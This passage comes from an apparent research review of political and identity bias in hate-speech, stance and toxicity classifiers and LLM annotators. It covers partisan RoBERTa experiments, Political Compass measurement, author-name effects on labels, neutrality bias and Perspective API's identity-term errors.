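| Right news | 88.45 | 80.66 | 86.51 | 85.69 |
| Right Reddit | 88.34 | 80.19 | 86.01 | 85.05 |

On hate speech, the best and worst partisan versions are 0.44 points apart. A platform that looked only at these scores would have little reason to prefer one version over another. On misinformation, the gap is 2.6 points, and no partisan version beats the original RoBERTa. Politics may not explain all of that loss, since further training on short Reddit posts could do some harm whatever their slant. Fine-tuning the versions trained on centre text would have shown how much harm, but the comparison left them out.

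### Different errors for different groups

The scores for individual target groups differ more. These are accuracies on hate speech, in percent:

| Target of the post | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
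| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Latinx people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning versions are better at detecting hate against minorities, and that right-leaning versions tend to be better when the target is a dominant group such as men or white people. Their figures support the claim about minorities fairly well, since both left-leaning versions beat both right-leaning versions for Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latinx targets, and for women.

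The claim about dominant groups has weaker support. For men, the right-news version has the best score and the right-Reddit version has the worst, 83.69, which is also the lowest in the table. For white people, the right versions lead, but the right-news version is only 0.13 points ahead of the left-news one. The scores for single groups have no error ranges, so a gap that small may be chance.

Accuracy also depends more on the target group than on the partisan text a version was trained on. Each version's accuracy differs by four to six points between its best and worst groups. For nine of the ten groups, the four versions are less than two points apart.

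Precision and recall show which kinds of mistakes a classifier makes, which accuracy alone does not. The right-Reddit version caught 87.4% of the hateful posts about Black people, compared with 84.7% for the left-news version, but its precision was lower, at 76.4% compared with 82.4%. If 300 of 1,000 posts about Black people were hateful, the right-Reddit version would miss 38 and wrongly flag 81, while the left-news version would miss 46 and wrongly flag 54. The right-Reddit version also had the highest recall of the four for hate against Muslims, Jews and women.

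So its weakness on these groups is over-flagging. This is not apparent from the paper's examples, which include a racist post about "race mixing" with Asians that both right-leaning versions failed to flag.

The misinformation results show a similar pattern by news outlet but are based on less data. The left versions scored 87.57 and 84.86 on items from CNN, and the right versions scored 89.19 and 90.81. The left versions did slightly better on average on items from Fox News. NPR and Breitbart are exceptions. The right-Reddit version did worst on NPR, and the left-Reddit version did worst on Breitbart. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 185 items from CNN, 46 from Breitbart and 27 from National Review. If those sizes are right, the best and worst versions differ by eleven items on CNN and by five on Breitbart.

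### Combining the partisan versions

Feng and colleagues suggest using these differences in a "partisan ensemble", which combines the predictions of versions with different leanings. The ensemble's balanced accuracy was 90.21 on hate speech and 90.88 on misinformation, compared with 88.78 and 88.61 for the best single partisan version.

That is a useful gain, but political variety may not be the cause. Combining separately trained classifiers usually helps even if they all have the same leaning, because their random errors partly cancel. The study compared the partisan ensemble only with single models, but a fair comparison would need an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTas. An ensemble also takes more computing power to run, and someone may have to settle the cases where its members disagree, which could be numerous on contested categories.

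They also suggest choosing the additional text to suit the task. A platform looking for white-supremacist hate speech could train its model further on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. Whoever chose those communities would bring their own politics to the choice.

### The biased classifier was a small one

The classifiers in this experiment were small models fine-tuned on about twenty times as many labelled examples as Hakimi and colleagues' encoders, but their errors still depended on the text they were trained on before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small model therefore does not remove training-data bias, even with plenty of labels.

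Training on text selected for its partisanship changed most group accuracies by only a point or two, which is somewhat reassuring. But the partisan text was a small addition to a model that had already been pretrained. A skew throughout the pretraining data might have a larger effect, though this experiment can't show how much larger.

### What the Political Compass measures in an LLM

Most LLMs land in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, as did every model that *The Hidden Bias* (2025) tested. They may therefore make the same kinds of labeling errors as RoBERTa trained on left-leaning text, but showing this requires a sound measure of their lean and evidence that the lean affects their labels.

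The questionnaire is poorly suited to the first task. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out its unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and only 0.47 for a social one. The economic score therefore depends on fewer, more heavily weighted statements, and its variance under random answers is 2.5 times that of the social score.

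Answering patterns unrelated to politics can also produce a political position. A model that always picks "strongly disagree" gets a social score of +4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian, while random answers average zero on both axes, which looks like centrism. RoBERTa's starting score of 2.97 could come partly from a tendency to fill the gap with words of disagreement, though Feng and colleagues' classification results don't depend on that score. The statements date from 2001 and reflect Western debates, and the zero point may not match the average voter in any country.

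To reduce such artefacts, Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in 14 languages. For each combination of model, numerical precision and assigned political role, they sampled 300 configurations that varied the language, the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and other details. They recorded the probability the model gave each of the four options instead of collecting written answers.

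The larger models in these two families still leaned left-libertarian. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, 71% of answers on economic statements leaned left and 70% on social statements leaned libertarian, where chance would give 50%. The smallest Gemma scored exactly 50% on both, so its position near the centre reflects a failure to respond to the content of the statements. Changing only the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so a single run of the questionnaire doesn't reliably measure how far a model leans.

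### From political roles to hate-speech labels

Debevc and colleagues also tested whether politics affects labels. They used the hate-speech collection from the RoBERTa experiment, cut down to 13,320 posts with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts for each of ten target groups. The models labelled the posts either with no assigned role or in a role such as "authoritarian right".

The roles had large effects on the questionnaire scores. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma had an economic score of −2.73 with no role, +6.94 in a free-market role and −7.42 in a Marxist one. The roles had a modest effect on hate-speech labels. Differences between roles accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of "hateful", on a scale from 0 to 1.

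The target group and the size of the model mattered more. The team measured detection by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one (guessing would give 0.5). Averaged over the eight models, AUC was 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for posts about women. AUC generally rose with model size, though not at every step.

This is weaker evidence against the RoBERTa finding than it looks. The figure for political roles averages over all ten groups, so if a role made a model stricter about hate against Muslims and laxer about hate against Christians, the two changes would largely cancel. Feng and colleagues found that kind of redistribution. An instruction to play a role also differs from a leaning acquired in training. Debevc and colleagues have not yet calculated whether models that score further left make different errors by target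 group.

Their results without any role already show very uneven treatment. Because half the posts are hateful, precision and recall are enough to work out the false-alarm rate. For the largest Gemma it comes out roughly as follows:

| Target of the post | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.59 | 0.96 | 67% |
| Black people | 0.56 | 0.80 | 63% |
| White people | 0.57 | 0.69 | 52% |
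| Women | 0.56 | 0.59 | 46% |
| Men | 0.64 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Christians | 0.71 | 0.60 | 25% |

The model flags two thirds of the harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people and a quarter of those about Christians. It also flags more of the harmless posts about white people than of those about women, so a left-leaning sensitivity doesn't explain the whole pattern. The posts also differ between groups, so the gaps may partly reflect how hard each group's posts are to judge.

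Prompted Gemma 3's balanced accuracy averages about 63% over the ten groups. The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored at least 88%, whichever partisan text it was trained on. The comparison is rough, because the test sets differ and RoBERTa had learned the dataset's labelling habits from 76,736 examples. Gemma 3 is also far behind the best LLMs of late 2026. Still, on these labels, the gap between the prompted and fine-tuned models is many times larger than any difference caused by the partisan text.

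Political roles lowered accuracy more on a smaller task, in which the models judged whether the wording of each of 30 debate topics was positive or negative towards its subject. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles each lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and a centrist role lowered it by less than 3. Thirty topics are too few to show which political role lowers accuracy most, but these results are reason enough to keep political roles out of a labelling prompt.

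### Where the left-libertarian lean comes from

Researchers disagree about whether LLMs get their political lean from pretraining text or from post-training. The answer matters for choosing a classifier because encoders such as RoBERTa do not go through the post-training that turns an LLM into an assistant.

Many researchers name pretraining text as the likely source of a model's political lean without testing it. *The Hidden Bias* and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) both do this, and the second also found that the lean grows with model size and is strongest in English. Feng and colleagues have experimental evidence that pretraining text can shift a model's political score, but only for RoBERTa and GPT-2. They also found BERT and its relatives more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suggest that older books shaped the BERT family and more liberal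 web text shaped the GPT models, but add that human feedback in the later GPT models may also have contributed.

An audit of open training data by Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus. It also provides evidence about when a model acquires its political stances, using OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data for each stage of training. The model's stances on eight policy issues already pointed in the same directions after pretraining as they did later. Their correlation with the training text was 0.92 for the main web corpus and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing pattern.

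But these correlations can't identify the source. The stances in the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so nearly any corpus would match nearly any model that leans the usual way. Base models, which have only been pretrained, also answered inconsistently. For one of them, Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

Evidence that post-training contributes to political bias comes partly from reward models, which score candidate answers during preference training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that every open reward model it tested favoured left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained reward models on true and false statements, excluding explicitly political content, and these still favoured the left in 11 of 12 cases. Preference training can thus push a model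 leftward even if nobody asks for political preferences. But a reward model starts from a pretrained model, so its lean may come from the pretraining text.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models from seven developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. They asked the models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents, such as the shooting down of an aircraft. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the question in reverse, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers were mostly coherent.

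Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was almost exactly neutral on China, but after post-training it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model towards the position one would expect from the developer's home country.

This shows convincingly that post-training can create a strong national preference, at least in Qwen. The evidence for a general rule is weaker, because six out of seven could be due to chance and only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. Bladon and Bent also concede that their base models may have had preferences that the questions didn't reveal. National loyalty is also different from a position on taxes or abortion.

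In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs about 24 disputes. Changing the language of the question altered the answers more than any other method they tried, and models tended to side with the country whose language was used. They attribute this tendency to pretraining text. The Chinese model DeepSeek took China's side on all five questions about China, while the other models mostly opposed it, which suggests that DeepSeek's developer also influenced its answers.

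Most plausibly, pretraining gives LLMs a mild left lean on domestic policy, and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) similarly cites evidence that base models are often fairly neutral and instruction-tuned ones lean further left. National loyalties seem to depend more on the developer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives pretraining a larger role. In that study, biases mostly stayed with the base model when different base models were fine-tuned on each other's instruction data. But those were cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), and political biases may behave differently.

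Settling the matter would require pretraining an LLM several times on text with different political balances and applying the same post-training each time. That would be very expensive, and none of these studies attempted it. If the reading above is right, a small encoder avoids the part of the political lean that post-training adds but keeps any that comes from its pretraining text.

### Left-leaning text and prejudiced text

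The leftward tilt only partly conflicts with Bender and colleagues' claim that training text over-represents white supremacist and misogynistic views. Ceron and colleagues' classifier labeled about 94% of the documents in OLMo 3's main corpus as neutral. A sexist joke or a demeaning description of an immigrant could be classed as neutral and so not affect the political balance.

In every corpus that Ceron and colleagues examined, documents supporting a liberal society outnumbered those opposing it, and left-leaning documents often concerned gender equality or the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities. These findings contradict the 2021 prediction if it means that web text argues against equality more often than for it. These audits did not test the narrower claim that hateful views are more common online than among the public.

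A left-leaning questionnaire score is also a poor measure of prejudice. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes a 2024 study in which LLMs showed little open racial prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when African American English signalled it. The bias was especially strong in models trained with human feedback. So a model can give liberal answers about racial equality and still judge a Black author's post more harshly.

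Political leaning explains little of the models' difficulty with hate against women. All four partisan versions of RoBERTa, left and right, were less accurate on posts about women than on posts about any of the ethnic and religious minorities or LGBTQ+ people. Average AUC was also lowest for women in the tests of Gemma and Qwen. Training text that treats misogyny as normal could produce this result, as Bender and colleagues would predict, but so could gold labels on which annotators disagreed more often. Neither experiment can separate these two explanations.

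## Stance labels on political posts: author cues and softened opinions

Stance detection directly tests how a model reads political opinion, which questionnaires and group error rates show only indirectly. The model must decide whether a text's author supports or opposes a given target, such as a policy or a politician. LLMs can make two errors here that matter for measuring public opinion. They may label a text differently depending on who supposedly wrote it, and they may label a clear opinion as neutral.

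### One sentence, four parties

In 2018 the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published an experiment testing whether party names influence human coders. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and randomly added party names. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could begin with "We Greens", name the Social Democrats (centre left), the People's Party (centre right) or the Freedom Party (far right) instead, or name no party. Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The Green name made "positive" more likely and the Freedom Party's name made "negative" more likely, while the two centrist names had no measurable effect.

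Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter models from Meta, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The four models each labelled all 200 statements in all five versions ten times, producing 40,000 labels in total. Across the models, the Green name raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the probability of "negative" by 17.2. The Social Democrats' name also raised the probability of "positive" by 6.7 points, though it did not affect the human coders' labels.

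An earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), compares LLMs directly with human coders and finds that the Green name raised "positive" labels by 22 points for human coders and 45.6 points for LLMs. The 45.6 figure comes from the same LLM labels as the 13.9 figure, but it is an estimate for a single middling statement, while 13.9 covers the whole collection, including statements so clear that no party name would change the answer. LLMs also answer more consistently than ten different people do, and this kind of statistical model produces a larger effect when answers are more consistent. The two-to-one ratio between LLMs and human coders is therefore a poor guide to how much more biased the LLMs are.

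Simpler counts support the general conclusion. Every LLM labeled negative-sounding statements negative nearly every time when they carried the Freedom Party's name, while the human coders did so 80% of the time. Adding the Social Democrats' name led GPT-4o to change 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed similar shares in both directions, which looks more like noise than bias.

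Telling the models to disregard the party did not help, and it slightly increased the positive tilt for the Greens and the Social Democrats. But the effect of naming a party disappeared on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases about less divisive subjects, on which no party had a well-known position. This fits Vallejo Vera and Driggers' explanation that the models learned from their training text which party says what about immigration. They say they can't check this because the developers don't disclose enough about that text.

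### "A person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the author's stated nationality. They had four LLMs (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) write 4,800 short opinion paragraphs on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every paragraph from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source, and the others attributed the paragraph to "a person", to a person from the United States, France or China, to an unnamed LLM, or to one of the four models.

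With no source named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models. Over all topics, DeepSeek had the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points. On politics and international relations, the drops were larger:

| Model | Change in agreement, compared with no named source (percentage points) |
|---|---|
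| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek scored a paragraph supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 scored a paragraph supporting universal public healthcare at 0.95 for "a person" and at 0 for "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system.

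Germani and Spitale therefore attribute the drops to an expectation that people agree with their governments, rather than to hostility towards Chinese people. The differences between topics support this explanation, because the effect of a general prejudice would be less likely to change direction with the subject. Chinese authorship had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement on the war in Gaza.

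This is weaker evidence about labelling than the Austrian experiment. The models rated agreement, so a model may have given a zero because the stated author seemed unlikely to have written the text, rather than because the claim seemed wrong. There were also no human raters, who might have reacted in the same way. The effects differed too, as a party name moved the label towards the party's usual position, whereas a nationality that clashed with the text lowered the rating. A researcher who knows only that a model reacts to the author can't predict which of these will happen.

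### What swapping the author can show

Both experiments are counterfactual tests, in which the researcher changes one detail and keeps everything else the same. If the label changes more than it does between repeated runs, the detail caused the change. The test requires no gold labels, which is useful when people dispute the correct answer.

A political questionnaire has neither of these strengths, and its score can differ from the model's description of its own politics. Debevc and colleagues found that models described themselves as centrist, while their answers to the individual statements placed them on the libertarian left.

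The counterfactual test shows that a label depends on the author, but not which of the two labels is right. It also misses any bias that affects all versions equally. For example, the two OpenAI models labelled the Austrian statements more negatively than the human coders did even when no party was named, and comparing parties would not reveal this. Some combinations are also implausible, such as a Freedom Party manifesto that praises open borders, and a model's reaction to these may reveal little about how it labels real posts.

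The test is simple enough for routine use. A press release about the nationality study, distributed by the German science news service idw, advises users to run each question with and without the source and compare the results.

Neither experiment included a small fine-tuned model, which could learn the same tendency if most of the Freedom Party posts in its training set were labeled "negative".

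### When the author belongs in the prompt

Using the author's identity to label a post is sometimes appropriate. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise of help or a threat. A reader could reasonably ask which party the speaker belongs to in order to tell which was meant.

*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) reports that summaries of users' earlier posts raised LLMs' accuracy in classifying their political stance by 17.5 to 38.5 percentage points. The highest accuracy was 74%, with Grok 2. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 20 posts, and posts with strong political signals helped more than a larger number of ordinary ones. But these summaries were based on what each user had written. A model given only a user's party or nationality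 has to infer the user's stance from what people in that group are assumed to think.

Whether to name the author in the prompt depends on what the label is for. The author's history is evidence if the label records what the person believes, but not if it records what the text expresses. If the researcher plans to compare parties, naming them in the prompt makes the study circular. The model labels Green statements as friendly to immigration partly because they are Green, and the researcher then reports that Green statements are friendlier. In content moderation, naming the author also raises a question of fairness, since two users who post the same sentence can expect the same decision.

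In these last cases, the researcher should remove the name, since asking the model to ignore it doesn't work. Even then, the wording may reveal the author's party. According to *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, GPT-4 identified a US politician's party from a single social media message with 93.4% accuracy. Such a guess may also influence the model's stance label, though none of these studies tested that.

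### Opposition that comes out as neutrality

The second problem, softening, appeared in a study of tweets about abortion. The tweets come from SemEval-2016, a competition in which research teams tested their systems on the same data. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados et al., 2020) later included them in a collection of seven tweet-classification tasks. The gold labels mark 67.5% of the 280 test tweets about abortion as against, 16.4% as in favour and 16.1% as neither.

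Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models with about 7 billion parameters each label six of these tasks: Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5. All three found far too little opposition to abortion and put too many tweets in the neutral category. Kotte calls this "neutrality bias". These are the percentages of tweets that each model labelled "against", under four prompts:

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen | Gold labels |
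|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 67.5 |
| Safety | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 | 67.5 |
| Function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 | 67.5 |

The plain prompt gave only the task. The safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant committed to fairness and avoiding harm. The function prompt instructed it to act as a deterministic classifier without opinions, and the reasoning prompt let it think briefly before answering. No prompt came within 13 points of the true share, and none improved the estimates from all three models by more than a point or two. With Mistral, a researcher could report that 37% or 54% of the tweets opposed abortion, depending on which of these reasonable prompts they chose.

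The apparent softening may have arisen because the models lacked SemEval's labelling rule. Under that rule, a tweet counts as "against" if a reader can infer opposition even indirectly, for example from support for someone who opposes the target. SemEval's *Task 6* page gives the example "A foetus has rights too! Make your voice heard." Chuang (2023), in *Tutorials on Stance Detection using Pre-trained Language Models*, describes a harder example, a tweet about how a pregnancy brings families closer together, from which a reader might infer opposition although it never mentions abortion. Kotte's prompts asked for the author's stance toward "abortion" (the original target was its legalisation) and listed three labels without explaining that indirect evidence counts, so a literal reader would often answer "none".

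Worked examples in the prompt could convey the rule, but tests of them give mixed results. Chuang found that ChatGPT and FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, outscored fine-tuned BERT models on the abortion tweets when the prompt included a few examples. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added four examples with written reasoning, which raised GPT-3.5's macro-F1 on the SemEval data from 52.8 to 67.6 but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 60.1 to 58.7.

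Li and colleagues also found that both of their models made errors because they tended to read a positive tone as support and a negative tone as opposition. Someone who is happy that voters have thrown out the government is expressing opposition in a positive tone, as is an opponent of abortion who tweets cheerfully about babies. A model that relies on tone will tend to miss this kind of opposition. Adding a warning about tone to the prompt slightly reduced the problem in GPT-3.5 but slightly increased it in Llama 2.

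Kotte's preferred explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that people approve of. There is some evidence for this tendency in other settings. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that answers became more socially desirable in 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire when the model could recognise the questionnaire. But a model that labels a tweet is describing someone else's opinion. The explanation would also be hard to prove wrong, because Kotte uses it both for models that flag too little hate speech and for models that flag too much.

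The study can't separate pretraining from post-training as the cause. Zephyr went through heavy preference training and softened opinions the most, but the three models also differ in their base models and training data. Comparing each model before and after post-training would give better evidence.

Results from three old 7-billion-parameter models cannot be generalized to the frontier models of 2026, which are far more capable and went through different post-training. Kotte acknowledges that larger models might show weaker or stronger biases. Size alone may not determine which. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which measured LLMs' own political stances using politicians' posts, found that neither larger models nor instruction tuning uniformly improved consistency. Kotte's evidence also covers only one topic on one platform. With 280 tweets, chance could explain a difference of a few points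 between prompts, but not a shortfall of 24 or 40 points.

### A correct total from wrong labels

On hate speech, Zephyr estimated the share of hateful tweets exactly right. Kotte used 500 test tweets, of which 215 (43%) were hateful according to the gold labels. With the plain prompt, Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others:

| Gold label | Zephyr flags | Zephyr does not flag |
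|---|---|---|
| Hateful (215) | 147 | 68 |
| Not hateful (285) | 68 | 217 |
| Total (500) | 215 | 285 |

The 68 false alarms offset the 68 missed tweets, so the estimated prevalence is still 215 of 500, or 43.0%. Yet 136 labels are wrong, more than a quarter of the sample. Almost a third of the tweets a researcher would quote or study as hate speech are not hateful according to the gold labels.

The errors cancel only because this sample happens to contain the right mixture. If the two error rates stay the same, the estimated share is

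0.684 × true share + 0.239 × (1 − true share).

Zephyr's estimate equals the true share only when that share is about 43%. On a platform where 10% of tweets are hateful, Zephyr would label 28% as hateful. If the true share doubled to 20%, Zephyr would label 33% as hateful, so the doubling would look like a modest rise. The formula can be reversed to correct the estimate if the two error rates are known, but measuring them requires gold labels from the same kind of text.

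Labels with fewer errors can produce a less accurate estimate of prevalence. When Zephyr reasoned before answering, its miss rate fell to 20.2% and its estimated prevalence rose to 47.0%. These figures imply about 43 misses and 63 false alarms, or roughly 30 fewer errors than before. A researcher who compared the prompts only by estimated prevalence would have chosen the one that produced more errors.

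Instead of softening, the other two models flagged too many harmless tweets. Mistral flagged 60.4% of them and Qwen 53.3%, which produced estimates of 75.2% and 70.6%. In the offensive-language task, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and raised very few false alarms. The direction of a model's errors on one task therefore doesn't predict their direction on another. Kotte recommends measuring both error rates on 50 to 100 labelled examples before using a model at scale. That is enough to notice errors this large, but not to estimate them precisely.

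### Fine-tuned models on the same tweets

Kotte's study reports macro-F1 scores for abortion stance of 0.47 for Zephyr, 0.65 for Mistral and 0.55 for Qwen, averaged over all three labels. Most published scores on these tweets average the F1 for "favour" and "against" and leave out "none", so they can't be compared directly with Kotte's. Barbieri and colleagues used the two-label average and reported 68.0 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 69.3 for a version trained further on tweets, but their scores cover abortion and four other targets.

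Gül, Lebret and Aberer (2024), in *Stance Detection on Social Media with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, provide a closer comparison. They used the 280 abortion tweets and the two-label measure throughout:

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 49.2 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 45.9 | 51.1 | 72.5 |
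| Mistral, 7 billion | 50.1 | 51.2 | 76.0 |

Fine-tuning on 653 labelled tweets raised every model's score by 13 to 27 points, while putting three examples in the prompt helped much less. With only 30% of the training tweets, Mistral still reached 73.7, though the smaller Llama 2 fell to 58.1. None of these models is small, so the gain comes from training on the task rather than from small size. Fine-tuned Mistral scored between 72 and 85 on each of the five targets, above RoBERTa's overall score of 68. Abortion was also unusually hard for prompted GPT-3.5, which scored 74.6 on the feminist movement and 82.8 on Hillary Clinton.

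Small models can do very well on an easier version of the task. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.94 and 0.92 for two small models on tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. Every tweet in that dataset either supported or opposed him, so there was no neutral label and the models couldn't mislabel an opinion as neutral.

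None of these studies reports what share of the abortion tweets its fine-tuned model labelled "against". A higher F1 makes a large shortfall in that label less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the training data, 54.4% of the tweets are "against", compared with 67.5% in the test data, so a fine-tuned model could learn to use the label too rarely.

Prompted models scored higher than a fine-tuned model on TweetEval's hate-speech test set. Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 9,000 tweets and obtained a macro-F1 of 76.5 on held-out tweets from the same period, but only 46.6 on the official test set, whose tweets came from another time and covered different topics. Kotte's three prompted models, which had no training on the task, obtained macro-F1 scores between 62 and 72 on 500 tweets from that test set. Training on labelled examples can hurt a small model's performance when the subject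 of the posts changes.

Small models may also learn the dataset's vocabulary instead of the task. *Stanceformer* (2024) hid the target from BERTweet, a BERT-style model for tweets, and the model's score fell by only 1.6%. It could label authors as for or against a target almost as well without the target in its input. Ignoring the target may do little harm when a tweet's subject is obvious, but it would matter when a tweet supports one target and opposes another.

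Li and colleagues trained a small RoBERTa model to correct an LLM's stance labels, using the tweet and the LLM's label and explanation as input. The training data included tweets rewritten to change their tone but not their stance, so that the model would learn not to rely on tone. They report that this reduced the LLMs' biases and improved on earlier methods. But the small model also learns any mistakes in the gold labels.

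The abortion data appears to contain mislabelled tweets. One tweet reads "you can't say you support women's rights but be against abortion", and its gold label is "against". GPT-3.5 and the Stanceformer model both predicted "favour", which looks correct but counted as an error, while BERTweet's prediction of "against" counted as correct.

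## Toxicity moderation: the Perspective classifier and its LLM successors

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is the most widely used classifier built for a single moderation task, and researchers have documented its errors for almost a decade. Since 2017 it has scored the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built the service into their comment systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 50 used it to measure the tone of online debate, 61 to grade LLM output, and 29 to filter LLM training text.

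Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool, and a change in Jigsaw's mission. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Many users will presumably switch to LLMs, which may or may not share Perspective's faults.

### Why "I am a gay man" looked toxic

The early classifier learned from comments on Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each of 127,820 comments as toxic or not, with toxic meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2017) found that models trained on these labels gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

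Word counts explain why. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test set, drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The same calculation for other terms gives these rough figures:

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
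|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

A model trained to predict these labels will treat "gay" as strong evidence of toxicity, because in this collection it was. Toxic comments also tended to be short, as most plain statements of identity are.

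The model could learn this bias even if the raters were unprejudiced and every label were correct, because it would still have seen many insults containing "gay" and few ordinary sentences that used the word. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) followed up this work with a large test set of real comments. It lists the mix of people who write online, the prejudices of the raters, and the way researchers choose which comments to label as possible sources of such a bias. For "gay", the word counts suggest that the bias came from the mix of comments in the collection.

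### Repairing the identity-term bias

Dixon and colleagues rebalanced the training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They assumed these passages were harmless, and when they checked 1,000 of them, 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages of each length to bring the toxic share down to the average. They also trained a control model on data with 4,620 random passages added instead.

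The team tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". For each term, they measured the gap between its false-alarm rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while the random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. With 51 terms, a single model's total can't exceed 51, so these figures presumably combine the ten training runs of each model. In that case, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. On the ordinary test set, the model separated toxic from harmless comments almost as well as before (an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.960).

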